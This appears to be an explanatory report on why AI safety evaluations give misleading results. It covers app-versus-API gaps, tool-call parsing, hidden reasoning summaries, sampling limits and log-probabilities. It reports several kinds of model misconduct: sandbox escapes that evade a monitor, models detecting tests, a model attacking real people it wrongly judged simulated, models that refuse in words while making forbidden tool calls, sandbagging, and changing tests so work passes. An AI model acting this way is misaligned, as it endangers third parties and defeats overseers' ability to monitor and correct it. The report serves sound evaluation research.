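Researchers have since built software that operates the apps through a web browser. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used it for *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, which compared seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks. They sent each question to both the app and the API within seconds, and repeated this five times. They turned off memory, and turned off tools where they could.

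Scores were 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API than in the app, but some differences were much larger. On WinoGrande, a set of puzzles about which person or thing a sentence refers to, GPT-5.4 Thinking answered 94% of the items correctly through the API and 75% in the app.

The biggest average difference was in sycophancy. The test came from ELEPHANT, a benchmark based on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a conflict. Researchers show the model the same conflict from each side and count it as sycophantic if it tells both people they were in the right.

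*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) used the same benchmark and also measured three milder habits, such as softening deserved criticism. The table shows the share of sycophantic responses in each study.

| Model | All four habits, API | All four habits, app | Siding with both people, API | Siding with both people, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
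| Source | Klem and Peters | Klem and Peters | Wang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% | 32.4% | 29.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% | 23.0% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% | 14.2% | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% | Not tested | Not tested |

Both studies found Claude and Gemini more sycophantic in the app than through the API. DeepSeek was less sycophantic in the app, and its rate of siding with both people fell from 82.3% through the API to 43.0% in the app. These differences matter for the whole field because a review that Klem and Peters cite found that 96% of 113 sycophancy studies relied mainly on APIs.

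Klem and Peters found that GPT-5.3 sided with both people 24.2 points more often in the app, while Wang and colleagues found a small difference in the other direction that could have been due to chance. Wang and colleagues used ChatGPT Enterprise accounts between March and May 2026, and the app may have behaved differently for other customers or at other times.

Results from longer conversations are also mixed. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 56 conversations of 20 turns. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, through the API as in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 behaved slightly worse in ChatGPT. OpenAI had described the API versions of both models as matching the app.

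Part of that gap may have come from OpenRouter, the reseller through which Kirgis and colleagues reached the API. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina stopped using OpenRouter for *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) when the scores models gave to statements through it differed by up to 10 points out of 100 from those given through the providers' own APIs.

How much the app and the API differ also depends on what the tester measures. *Challenges of Auditing* (Pu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared how ChatGPT and OpenAI's API answered 50 patients' questions. With GPT-5.3, the app's answers averaged 377 words and the API's 268, and 98% of the app's answers invited the user to continue, compared with 71% of the API's. With GPT-5.4, it was instead the API's answers that nearly always invited the user to continue. The medical content differed much less. App and API answers shared almost as many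 clinical concepts as repeated answers from the same source did.

Testers therefore can't correct an API result by adding a fixed number of points, because the size of the difference, and often its direction, depends on the model and the behaviour.

### One question to Grok

Scarso and colleagues describe a case where the app failed and the API didn't. They asked models to rate the scientific reliability of a passage claiming that migration and mixing erode a people's genetic continuity and weaken an evolved solidarity. Mainstream evolutionary biologists reject this kind of claim.

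Between 8 and 11 November 2025, Grok 4 gave it an average of 71.0 out of 100 in the web app and 24.8 through the API. About two weeks earlier, the app's ratings had averaged 33.2 and ranged from 10 to 92. The API's average did not change between the two periods.

| Possible explanation | Evidence | What a tester would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| xAI changed the app's system prompt | On 7 November, Elon Musk reposted a message about an update to Grok's system prompts | The full prompt before and after |
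| The app switched to another model | Later that month, Grok 4 Fast scored 70.0 through the API | The exact model behind each answer |
| The app used different sampling settings | The API tests used temperature 0, and the app's setting is unknown | The app's settings |
| The app added search results or account information | The testers started new chats and used two accounts, which doesn't rule this out | Everything the model read |
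| Other software altered the answer | None either way | The model's raw output |

Sampling settings alone are an unlikely cause, because the app's new ratings were consistently high. A switch to the Fast model fits the numbers well, but a new prompt might fit them too, and xAI could have made both changes at once.

Whether the prompt or the Fast model caused the failure matters to anyone who builds on Grok. Developers who use the API without the prompt have little to worry about if the prompt was the cause, but they will get the same failure if the cause was the Fast model and they choose that model.

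By February 2026, the positions had reversed. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 75.0 through the API, while the app answered 0 in 13 of 15 runs. In November, Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the passage in all 15 runs in the app but gave it a score of 25 every time through the API.

### What providers publish

Some providers publish part of what a tester would need. Anthropic has published system prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024, but in 2025 the published text left out the descriptions of tools such as web search. xAI began posting Grok's prompts in May 2025, but Scarso and colleagues report that it did not officially document the November change.

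Having the system prompt may not be enough to reproduce the app. Wang and colleagues added publicly circulating copies of the hidden prompts to API requests for five models. This made the API's answers less consistent from one run to the next, much like the app's. But the average absolute difference in accuracy between app and API barely changed, going from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the sampling and reasoning settings didn't close the gap either.

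The copies may have been incomplete or out of date, so the real prompts could have a larger effect. The app and the API may also have been running different versions of the model. Providers don't generally reveal which version produced an answer in the app, or how they route requests between models. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes such deployment details among the information that developers could give evaluators.

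Memory is harder to disclose because it differs for every user. Pu and colleagues also tested ChatGPT Health, a part of the app that can draw on a user's medical records. It activated for 42 of their 50 questions, and the other eight were all about somebody else's health. The researchers connected no records and used no memory, and the other comparisons of apps and APIs also avoided carrying over earlier chats. The difference between the app and the API could therefore be larger in ordinary use.

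Pu and colleagues cite a recent lawsuit that shows what API tests could miss. The suit alleges that ChatGPT tailored its health answers to a user's religious identity and didn't recommend immediate care for what turned out to be a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. A tester could include the same symptoms and religion in an API request, but couldn't reproduce what ChatGPT had stored about the user or how the app used that information.

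## What tool-call formats record and what they lose

Many products give the model tools, such as a web search, a company database or a way to send email. To use one, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its arguments, and other software runs the function. The model can therefore do harm through a tool call, and testers who read only the prose in its reply will miss it.

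### The path of one call

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested models in roles such as an assistant at a drug company that could call a function named query_clinical_data. Suppose a user with no right to see patient records asks for them, and the model decides to fetch them.

| Step | What happens | How the harmful call can go missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | The tester lists each tool's name, purpose and parameters in JSON Schema, a standard way to describe structured data | The server rejects the definition, so the model never has the tool |
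| 2. Template | The chat template turns the definitions and earlier messages into tokens | A formatting error leads the model to write plain text instead of a call |
| 3. Model | The model writes the function's name and arguments between control tokens | The model gets a name or an argument slightly wrong |
| 4. Parser | The parser moves the call into its own field of the reply | The parser discards a call it can't read |
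| 5. Harness | The test harness runs the function, or a simulated version of it | The harness logs only the calls that ran, so a blocked attempt leaves no trace |
| 6. Result | The result goes back as a tool message, and the model calls again or writes its answer | The grader reads only the final answer |

When the model makes a call, the finish reason normally changes from "stop" to "tool_calls", and the text field may be empty. If it is empty, a harness that searches the text for refusals will count the message as a failure, while one that searches for harmful text will count the same message as a pass.

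Some of these losses produce an error. In *Tool Calling Specification Violation on Moonshot API*, a developer of the coding tool Kilocode complained that a server run by Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, rejected tool definitions with true-or-false parameters, even though the standard allows them.

Blocked calls are easier to overlook. Cartagena and Teixeira ran their scenarios with and without software that stopped forbidden calls, and scored each attempt before the software acted. They detected no difference in how often models attempted forbidden calls, though they could have missed one smaller than about 10 percentage points. With blocking on, personal data appeared in the models' answers 6 to 31 percentage points less often. A tester who logged only completed calls would have mistaken the software's blocking for restraint by the models.

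The harm may also be in the tool call's arguments. In some GPT-5.2 runs, the written answer showed "[REDACTED]" while the arguments contained the actual Social Security numbers and dates of birth. A grader that read only the answer would have credited the model with protecting them.

When the provider runs a tool on its own servers, as OpenAI can with web search, the harness doesn't handle the last two steps. It receives only the record the provider returns, which may be only a summary, and the tester can't substitute an invented result. On Claude Opus 5.5, even the short notes the model writes between calls come back blank by default.

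Even a complete record of the calls may not be enough to reveal a failure. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, had models try to escape simulated sandboxes, environments that limit what a program can reach. A monitor checked the models' actions but didn't read their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out in the weakest sandbox succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The figure excludes the 64% of its runs in which the model refused.

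### How a parser lost valid calls

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces several of these faults in one case. vLLM is open-source software for running models, and an engineer used it to run Kimi K2 on Moonshot's own test of 4,000 requests. Moonshot's API had produced 1,286 valid tool calls on this test. The vLLM setup produced 218.

The engineer found three causes. One was that vLLM didn't pass on the setting that adds the marker opening the assistant's turn, so Kimi continued the conversation as plain text. Another was that vLLM converted empty text fields into lists, which the template then printed into the prompt as code.

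The third fault was in the parser, which expected each call's identifier to look like "functions.search:2". When Kimi instead wrote "search:2", as it sometimes did, the parser hit an error and discarded the otherwise valid call. Kimi's developers explained that the model tends to imitate identifiers in the conversation's history, which may come from another system.

The engineer found these faults by applying the template separately, sending the resulting string to vLLM's raw-text endpoint and reading the unparsed output. Customers of a closed model can't do any of this. If they had run a safety test on a service with the same faults, they would have recorded about a sixth as many calls as on Moonshot's API, and most of the missing calls would have looked like ordinary text answers.

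After the repairs, 1,007 of Kimi's 1,325 tool calls on vLLM were valid. Some of the remaining failures were calls to tools that the request hadn't offered, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's API prevents such calls with a component called the Enforcer, which lets the model write only tokens that match the offered tools.

Moonshot's perfect score therefore applies to Kimi running with the Enforcer. A safety tester would want to know that a model tries to use tools nobody has given it, and in this case those attempts were visible in the less polished setup but not through the official API.

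### The same open model on different hosts

Moonshot AI built the *K2 Vendor Verifier* because customers kept reporting that Kimi's tool calls worked better with some hosts than others. The test sends the same 4,000 requests to each host, counts the tool calls, and checks whether their arguments fit the schema. It also compares which requests led to a call on each host with which did on Moonshot's own API.

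Precision P is the share of the host's calls that Moonshot's API also made, and recall R is the share of Moonshot's calls that the host also made. The agreement score is 2PR/(P + R). Moonshot's API averaged only about 84% on repeat runs because sampling is random, so Moonshot accepts scores above 80%. The table shows some of the results for the September 2025 version of Kimi K2, tested that November.

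| Host | Calls | Valid calls | Share valid | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 1,274 | 100% | Reference |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 1,453 | 100% | At least 80% |
| Chutes | 1,271 | 1,229 | 96.7% | At least 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 911 | 72.0% | At least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% |
| Nebius | 644 | 544 | 84.5% | 50.6% |

At Groq, every call was well formed, but the model called tools for a noticeably different set of requests, a problem that checking only for valid calls would miss. A host's score with one model is also a poor guide to its score with another. On the same day, 100% of DeepInfra's calls were valid with this version of Kimi, compared with 86.9% with Kimi K2 Thinking.

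Moonshot sells access to its own API, so it benefits when other hosts look worse, but it has published the test code and half of the requests. EvalScope's *k2 verifier* packages the test so others can run it. A tester could use it to check a host before running a safety benchmark there.

Moonshot designed the test to measure reliability, so it can't show how many harmful calls a host would lose. It also doesn't show whether a host with too few calls is discarding them or running the model in a way that produces fewer. Moonshot has since released a broader set of six tests. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* warns that trust in open models would collapse if users couldn't distinguish a model's defects from a host's engineering errors.

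### Refusing in words and calling anyway

Even when every call reaches the log, the text and the calls can point to different conclusions. Suppose a tester runs 200 harmful scenarios and gets these results:

| | Makes the forbidden call | Doesn't make it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses in text | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| Doesn't refuse in text | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 70 | 130 | 200 |

A grader that reads the text counts the 50 replies without a refusal as failures, a rate of 25%. A grader that reads the calls counts 70, a rate of 35%. The graders agree on only 40 failures, so they differ more than their fairly close rates suggest. The call grader counts 30 failures that the text grader passed, and passes 10 replies that the text grader counted as failures.

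The 30 calls made despite a refusal are 15% of all runs, 20% of refusals and 43% of forbidden calls. Researchers have used different denominators to report this mismatch, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

Cartagena and Teixeira mainly use the first two. They gave six leading models simulated tools in six regulated fields, such as finance and law, and sent requests meant to bypass the models' safety training. They used fixed rules, rather than another model, to decide which calls were forbidden. They ran each scenario under three system prompts: one neutral, one that stressed safety, and one that encouraged tool use.

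The prompt that encouraged tool use told GPT-5.2 to call the relevant tools before responding. Under this prompt, the model refused 266 times, and in 211 of those runs (79%) it also made a forbidden call. It may have followed the instruction, looked at the records and then declined to share them. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge this possibility, but point out that in a real system the query would already have gone through.

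The results under the safety prompt are harder to explain away, because that prompt instructed models to check that an action was authorised before calling any tool. In 219 runs, a model still refused in text and made a forbidden call. These runs made up 1% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusals and 31% of DeepSeek V3.2's, with the other four models in between.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, found the same mismatch in requests with no special wording. They asked seven small open models to use a given web page for a harmful purpose, and let each model decide whether to fetch the page. Of the harmful requests that led to a call, 33.6% also produced a written refusal in the same turn. This percentage uses the third denominator, which gives 43% in the invented example.

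The tool in this study only read web pages, so most of the potential harm was in the answer that followed. Mistral-7B gave a harmful answer without fetching anything for 59.5% of the harmful requests. If only its calls had been graded, it would have looked like the safest of the seven models, because it fetched the page for only 7.8% of those requests. The 10 replies in the example that neither refuse nor call could also be harmful answers given without a call.

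Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) made a looser comparison in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They gave five open models matched versions of 384 harmful requests, with and without tools. Of the requests a model refused in ordinary chat, 10% to 52% led to an unsafe call in the version with tools. The refusal and the call came from separate runs, and the version with tools named the tool to use, so the change in wording may account for part of the difference.

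Models also differ in how readily they call tools at all. Under Cartagena and Teixeira's neutral prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21–33% for the other models, but it made no calls at all in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11–24% of the time.

Encouraging DeepSeek to use tools raised its rate of avoiding forbidden calls from 21% to 50%, mainly because it made fewer calls of every kind. Cartagena and Teixeira had expected the opposite and couldn't explain the result. They reached DeepSeek through the reseller OpenRouter, so a fault at a host might be responsible, but it would have to affect one system prompt much more than the other two. In the invented example, a host that lost half the calls at random would cut the call grader's figure from 35% to 17.5%.

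Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that models choose words and tool calls through partly separate processes, and that safety training has mostly targeted the words. Nawal and colleagues tested the connection between the two by training their models on 80 written refusals that contained no tool calls. Harmful calls fell by 20, 55 and 62 points in three models that still used the tool for harmless requests. In the other four, the training also damaged harmless tool use.

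Gupta and colleagues measured a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing in five models. The pattern was weaker in four of them when tools were available. Restoring it prevented only some of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from calling any tools. The two kinds of refusal seem to be connected, but testers can't infer one from the other.

### The end of forced tool use on new Claude models

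An API can let the tester control whether the model calls a tool. In Anthropic's API, the setting "auto" lets the model decide and "none" prevents calls. On models that support forced tool use, "any" requires the model to call some tool and "tool" requires it to call a particular one.

When a model rarely calls tools, testers can force a call to see which arguments it chooses. But the model can't decline a forced call, so a harmful one is weak evidence that the model would choose to act. Testers also force tool calls for scoring, by making a grading model return its verdict through a function with fixed fields.

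According to Anthropic's release notes, Claude Fable 5.1 launched on 1 September 2026 without support for the tool-choice settings "any" and "tool", which force the model to call a tool. Claude Opus 5.5 doesn't support them either and returns an error if a request uses them, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. Anthropic gives no reason on either page, but forced calls, like prefill, may work poorly with models that always reason first.

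The change affects an earlier study by Wu and colleagues, which found that safety training for chat often failed to carry over to function calls. According to Cartagena and Teixeira, that study relied on forced function execution, so nobody can repeat it in that form on the new Claude models. Tests of whether a model chooses to call a function, such as the one by Nawal and colleagues, use automatic choice and still work on those models.

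Anthropic suggests two replacements. One is a "strict" setting, which makes the arguments fit the schema but doesn't guarantee that the model will call the tool. The other is to say in the prompt when the tool applies, but results can depend heavily on the prompt's wording. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, changing the system prompt moved the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 percentage points for Claude and 57 for GPT-5.2.

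A tester who forced tool calls on Claude Opus 5 and switches to "auto" for Opus 5.5 has changed both the model and the test. If the newer model makes fewer harmful calls, that may only be because "auto" lets it make no calls at all.

### Signs that a tool is simulated

Safety testers rarely connect a model to real patient records or bank accounts. They write functions that return invented data, and these functions often behave unlike real systems. Cartagena and Teixeira's tools didn't require a login or limit the number of requests, and they returned all their data in response to every request. A model that requests the side effects from one drug trial and receives every patient's file has some evidence that it is being tested.

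Tool definitions can also look suspicious. Gupta and colleagues gave models five tools in each domain and wrote one rule per tool to detect misuse. Some tools had a switch for including protected health information or a field for an approval ticket. Real software can have such features, but a short list of tools that each have an obvious way to be misused looks a lot like a test.

Invented results can also contradict information the model already has, as happened when Anthropic's maths tool returned a wrong answer. OpenAI says its newer models can often recognise tests. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises developers to make tool responses realistic because inconsistencies can reveal a test.

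A simulation can also mislead a model in the other direction. In one of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs, Claude recognised the prompt as an attempt to manipulate it and said it shouldn't help bypass security. It then requested four production passwords and keys, reasoning that the tools had their own access controls and would block anything improper. The harness did block the requests in that run, but in the version without blocking, the tools would have returned the data, so Claude was relying on a safeguard that the simulation didn't always include.

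### A model that suspected a test in 96% of cases

On 2 December 2026, UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

The figure counts how often the model considered the possibility. It doesn't measure how often this changed the model's behaviour, or whether the tools, the task or something else prompted the thought.

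Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 came closer to measuring the effect on behaviour. From readings of the model's internal activity, Anthropic judged that treating the situation as a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. The audit and UK AISI's test used different scenarios, so the 43% isn't a share of the 96%.

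Researchers could measure the effect of format by giving a model the same task twice, once with neat tool definitions and invented results and once with the clutter of a real system. The closest published comparison is the earlier one of gpt-oss-20b under three chat templates, but it didn't vary the tools.

The task may raise more suspicion than the format does. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) argues that some suspicion may be unavoidable, because many of the risks testers care about arise only in high-stakes jobs that models probably don't do yet. If someone asks a model to run a laboratory's security and gives it an opportunity to sabotage the work, realistic tool results won't make the situation ordinary. Format probably adds to a model's suspicion, but there is no good evidence that it explains most of the 96%.

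A security incident at UK AISI in July 2026 also suggests that realism has limits. During a test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) re-created the situation in simulation. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

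The model correctly believed it was in a test but was mistaken about who was part of it. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A tester who discarded every such run would have missed the kind of reasoning that accompanied a real attack.

### Replaying real work

One way to make tests more realistic is to take a recorded session from ordinary use and have a model continue it from a chosen point. The history then contains real tool definitions and results, including messy ones. The UK AISI case study used sessions in which the institute's own staff had worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to check how realistic its test scenarios were. It looked at whether models brought up being tested when no one had asked, and whether they could tell test sessions from real ones when asked.

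Such a comparison would also help interpret the 96% figure. If Mythos 5.2 considers that it may be in a test during half of its ordinary work, the figure is weaker evidence about the test scenarios than if the model almost never does.

Replay works best for testing the model's next action. If the model makes a different call from the recorded one, there is no recorded result to return, so the tester has to run a real tool or invent one. Ordinary coding sessions also contain few opportunities for serious harm, and a tester who adds one has to write it convincingly.

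The format of the old session can also cause trouble, as the copied identifiers did for Kimi on vLLM. Moonshot's API avoids this by renaming the old identifiers before the model reads them. Testers who replay sessions on a host that doesn't rename them may lose some of the calls they set out to observe, unless they convert the identifiers themselves.

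## Hidden reasoning, missing probabilities and locked conversation history

A tester who replays a recorded session also has to replay the model's reasoning trace, the reasoning it wrote before each answer or tool call, because many models use it in later turns. People who run an open model can read and change the trace. Customers of the leading closed models get a summary, an encrypted block or nothing they can read, and in the second half of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted what customers can do with the encrypted version.

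### What the APIs return

| Model | What the customer gets by default | What the customer can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | The full trace | |
| Claude 4 to Claude Opus 4.6 | A summary and an encrypted copy | On some models, the encrypted copy alone |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and later | An encrypted copy with the text left blank | A summary |
| OpenAI's closed reasoning models | No text, plus an encrypted copy if OpenAI isn't storing the conversation | A summary |
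| gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model | The full trace | |

Anthropic has gradually shown less of its models' reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its whole reasoning trace, while the Claude 4 models return a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). On newer models, the API leaves the summary blank unless the customer changes a setting, and Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw trace. A test harness written for Opus 4.6 that saves the default summaries would keep running on Opus 4.7 but save empty strings.

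OpenAI also doesn't return the raw reasoning trace. Customers can request a summary, though for the latest models they may first have to verify their organisation. OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens used, so a tester can see that a model used 20,000 of them on a simple request, but not why. The company's open model, gpt-oss, does return the reasoning itself, as a user on OpenAI's forum found in *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*.

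Requesting a reasoning summary doesn't guarantee one. In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a forum reply confirms that three GPT-5 models were returning empty summaries under one of the documented settings. An earlier thread, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, describes missing summaries on OpenAI's o3 as "known and expected", particularly when the request includes tools, as tests of AI agents nearly always do. A script that searched those summaries for signs of bad intent would have found none, which would have looked like evidence that the model had behaved well.

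### Failures that show mainly in the reasoning

An AI agent that deletes a log file may be freeing disk space or hiding a mistake, and the tool call looks the same either way. The reasoning trace may be the only place where the model states its intention.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested may also show only in its reasoning. A model that thinks "this is probably an evaluation" and then behaves well produces the same answer as one that behaves well without the thought. The UK AISI researchers who re-created Claude Mythos 5's attack on real people could see the attacks in its actions, but they needed its reasoning to learn that it often believed its targets were simulated.

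Deliberate underperformance is even harder to detect from answers. A model that gets 60% on a chemistry test may know no more than that, or may be holding back. Charnock and colleagues say a main benefit of giving evaluators the reasoning trace is that it can help them distinguish refusals and apparent underperformance from the real limit of a model's abilities. The trace isn't conclusive, though, because a model can hold back without writing that it is doing so.

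It is much less clear whether summaries preserve these signs. Anthropic says its summaries keep the "key ideas" of the reasoning. A different model writes them, and the model under test never sees them. If the reasoning is 10,000 tokens of work on a database problem, the summary could easily omit a remark such as "this may be a test" as not being a key idea. This is an inference from how summaries work, and neither Anthropic's page nor OpenAI's guide gives a figure for how often such remarks survive.

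An outside tester could measure this on an open model by having another model summarise its full traces and counting what the summaries leave out. But the result would apply only to that summariser, and providers change theirs. Suppose 40 of 100 traces each contain a remark expressing suspicion, and the summaries keep 25 of those remarks. If a terser summariser keeps only 10 for the next version, the rate of suspicious remarks will seem to have fallen from 25% to 10%, even if the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

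Summaries can also mislead because a grader could mistake their wording for the model's own. OpenAI's sample summary, for a question about the capital of France, includes the phrase "I'm looking at a straightforward question." It is safest to treat a worrying statement in a summary as a reason to investigate, and to conclude very little from the absence of one.

### Always-on thinking and blank progress notes

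Customers can't turn off reasoning on Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic calls this always-on thinking, but the model adjusts how much it thinks and sometimes doesn't think at all. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* warns that no effort level guarantees a thinking block on every request, and that thinking tends to decrease as a conversation gets longer. So testers need to distinguish a blank block, where the model reasoned and Anthropic withheld the text, from a missing block.

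Testers who can turn reasoning off can check whether it causes a failure. If a model cheats on a coding task only with reasoning on, the cheating probably depends on planning. Claude Opus 5 still allows this comparison at most effort levels. However, Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* reports that with reasoning off, Opus 5 occasionally writes a tool call into its text, where it never runs. Testers who count only completed calls could mistake this for restraint. On Opus 5.5, the nearest substitute for turning reasoning off is lowering the effort setting, but this reduces the work the model puts into the whole response as well as its reasoning.

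Between tool calls, Claude may write a short note about what it has found and what it will do next. Opus 5 returned these notes as ordinary text, but Opus 5.5 returns them as thinking blocks, and the "display" setting determines what the customer can read.

| Display setting | Reasoning | Progress notes |
|---|---|---|
| "omitted" (the default) | Blank | Blank |
| "updates" (a trial feature) | Blank | Summarised |
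| "summarized" | Summarised | Summarised, and impossible to distinguish from the reasoning |

In Anthropic's example, the model writes a note that it has confirmed a login fault and is about to edit auth.py. If it instead wrote "the test still fails, so I'll change the expected value", a harness that logged such notes on Opus 5 would record an admission of cheating. The same harness on Opus 5.5 would record only the edit, with no error to show that anything was missing.

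Setting the display to "summarized" recovers most of this. But a remark addressed to the user then looks the same as a private thought, and the difference matters for some questions. For example, changing a test is less serious if the model tells the user. The model also writes fewer notes at high effort and in long chains of tool calls, so a lack of notes isn't evidence of concealment.

### Sampling controls

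Testers have also lost some control over how the provider picks each token. The main control is temperature. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1, raising the temperature to 2 makes them 0.75 and 0.25, and lowering it to 0.5 makes them about 0.99 and 0.01. Testers use low temperatures to get repeatable answers and higher ones to bring out unusual behaviour. Two other settings discard unlikely tokens before one is picked. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

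Claude Opus 4.7 and nearly all later Claude models return an error for any non-default value of these settings. Anthropic removed them from the message functions of its Python library on 20 August 2026, and under the API version it released on 21 October, requests that include them fail on every model. Some OpenAI reasoning models accept temperature and top-p when the customer sets reasoning effort to "none", according to a forum user in *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reject that effort setting, so customers can't use this method with them.

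Anthropic's default top-p is 0.99, so at each step the software discards the least likely tokens, up to 1% of the total probability. A bad answer that has to begin with one of those tokens will never appear, however many samples the tester takes. This result is accurate for the model as served, since API customers can't draw the token either, but it doesn't describe the weights or an app that samples differently.

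### Looking for a one-in-10,000 behaviour

Rare failures matter because popular models answer many requests. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 answers would occur about 100 times a day in a product that gives a million answers a day.

The obvious way to find it is to ask the question repeatedly. If the behaviour has probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent samples is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.95 with p = 0.0001 gives

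n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956,

or about 30,000 samples. After 10,000 samples, the chance of having seen it is only 63%.

This is affordable for a single prompt. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens, so 30,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each, including the hidden reasoning, would cost about $600. But testers rarely know in advance which prompt matters, and checking 1,000 prompts this way would cost about $600,000. Measuring the behaviour's rate would cost much more than seeing it once, because an estimate accurate to within about 20% requires roughly 100 instances, which means about a million samples per prompt.

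Log-probabilities offer a shortcut. A tester who knows the bad answer can supply it and read off how likely the model was to write each part. Take a five-token answer whose tokens have these probabilities, each given the prompt and the tokens before it:

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001.

The model can score all five tokens in one pass because the tester has already supplied the text. Software adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities, which avoids extremely small numbers for long answers. Here the natural logarithms sum to about −9.21.

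The same idea reduces noise in ordinary tests. If a model picks the right option on a multiple-choice question 30% of the time, estimating that rate from 100 samples gives a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points. The log-probability of the right option gives the rate directly.

### One wording is not a behaviour

The 0.0001 is the probability of exactly those five tokens. A model offering to delete a company's backups might write "I'll delete the backups", "Deleting the backups now" or thousands of other things. The probability of the behaviour is the sum of the probabilities of all these wordings, so any one of them gives only a lower bound. A tester can raise the bound by adding up the probabilities of many wordings, as long as no wording is the beginning of another, which would count some answers twice. But the total will still leave out wordings the tester hasn't thought of.

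Sampling, by contrast, covers every wording and can turn up behaviour nobody expected, but the tester then needs a grader to recognise it.

Hidden reasoning adds another difficulty. A reasoning model answers after writing a trace, so the probability of answer a to prompt x is an average over all the traces r it might have written:

P(a | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) × P(a | x, r).

Computing an answer's probability straight after the prompt measures how likely the model is to give that answer without thinking. With an open model, a tester could instead sample 200 reasoning traces, compute the answer's probability after each and take the average. This may need far fewer samples than waiting for the answer to appear, unless the behaviour depends on a rare line of reasoning.

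### Why chat APIs don't score supplied answers

When a chat API offers log-probabilities, they cover text the model has just written. OpenAI describes its option as including them "with assistant messages". To score an answer written by the tester, the server would have to place that answer in the assistant's turn, as with prefill, and return probabilities for words the model didn't generate.

On models that still list the 20 most likely tokens, a tester can find an upper bound on an answer's probability. If the first token of a five-token answer has probability 0.1, it must be among the ten most likely, so it will be on the list, and the whole answer has a probability of at most 0.1. Without prefill, the tester can't make the model continue from that token to find the other four probabilities.

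Providers have had a security reason to be careful about sharing log-probabilities since at least 2024. Charnock and colleagues cite research from that year by Carlini and colleagues as evidence that log-probabilities can reveal internal details of a closed model, such as its size and architecture. They also help competitors imitate a model, because they carry more information than the output token alone.

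These are good reasons not to give every customer detailed log-probabilities, but weaker reasons to refuse a vetted tester a single rounded total log-probability for an answer the tester supplies, which would probably reveal much less. Charnock and colleagues class log-probabilities as "grey-box" access, a level between ordinary API use and full access to the model's internals.

### Changing one fact and rerunning the rest

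When a model misbehaves in a long conversation, the tester usually wants to know which part caused it. One way to find out is counterfactual replay, in which the tester changes one earlier fact, leaves everything else alone and runs the model again.

For example, an agent reads an email saying that nobody checks the server logs at night, and ten steps later it copies files it shouldn't touch. The tester edits the email to say that a colleague checks the logs every hour, then runs each version 100 times. If the model copies the files in 40 runs with the original email and 12 with the edited one, the gap is 28 percentage points, give or take about 12. That would show that the model's behaviour depends on whether the email suggests somebody will notice.

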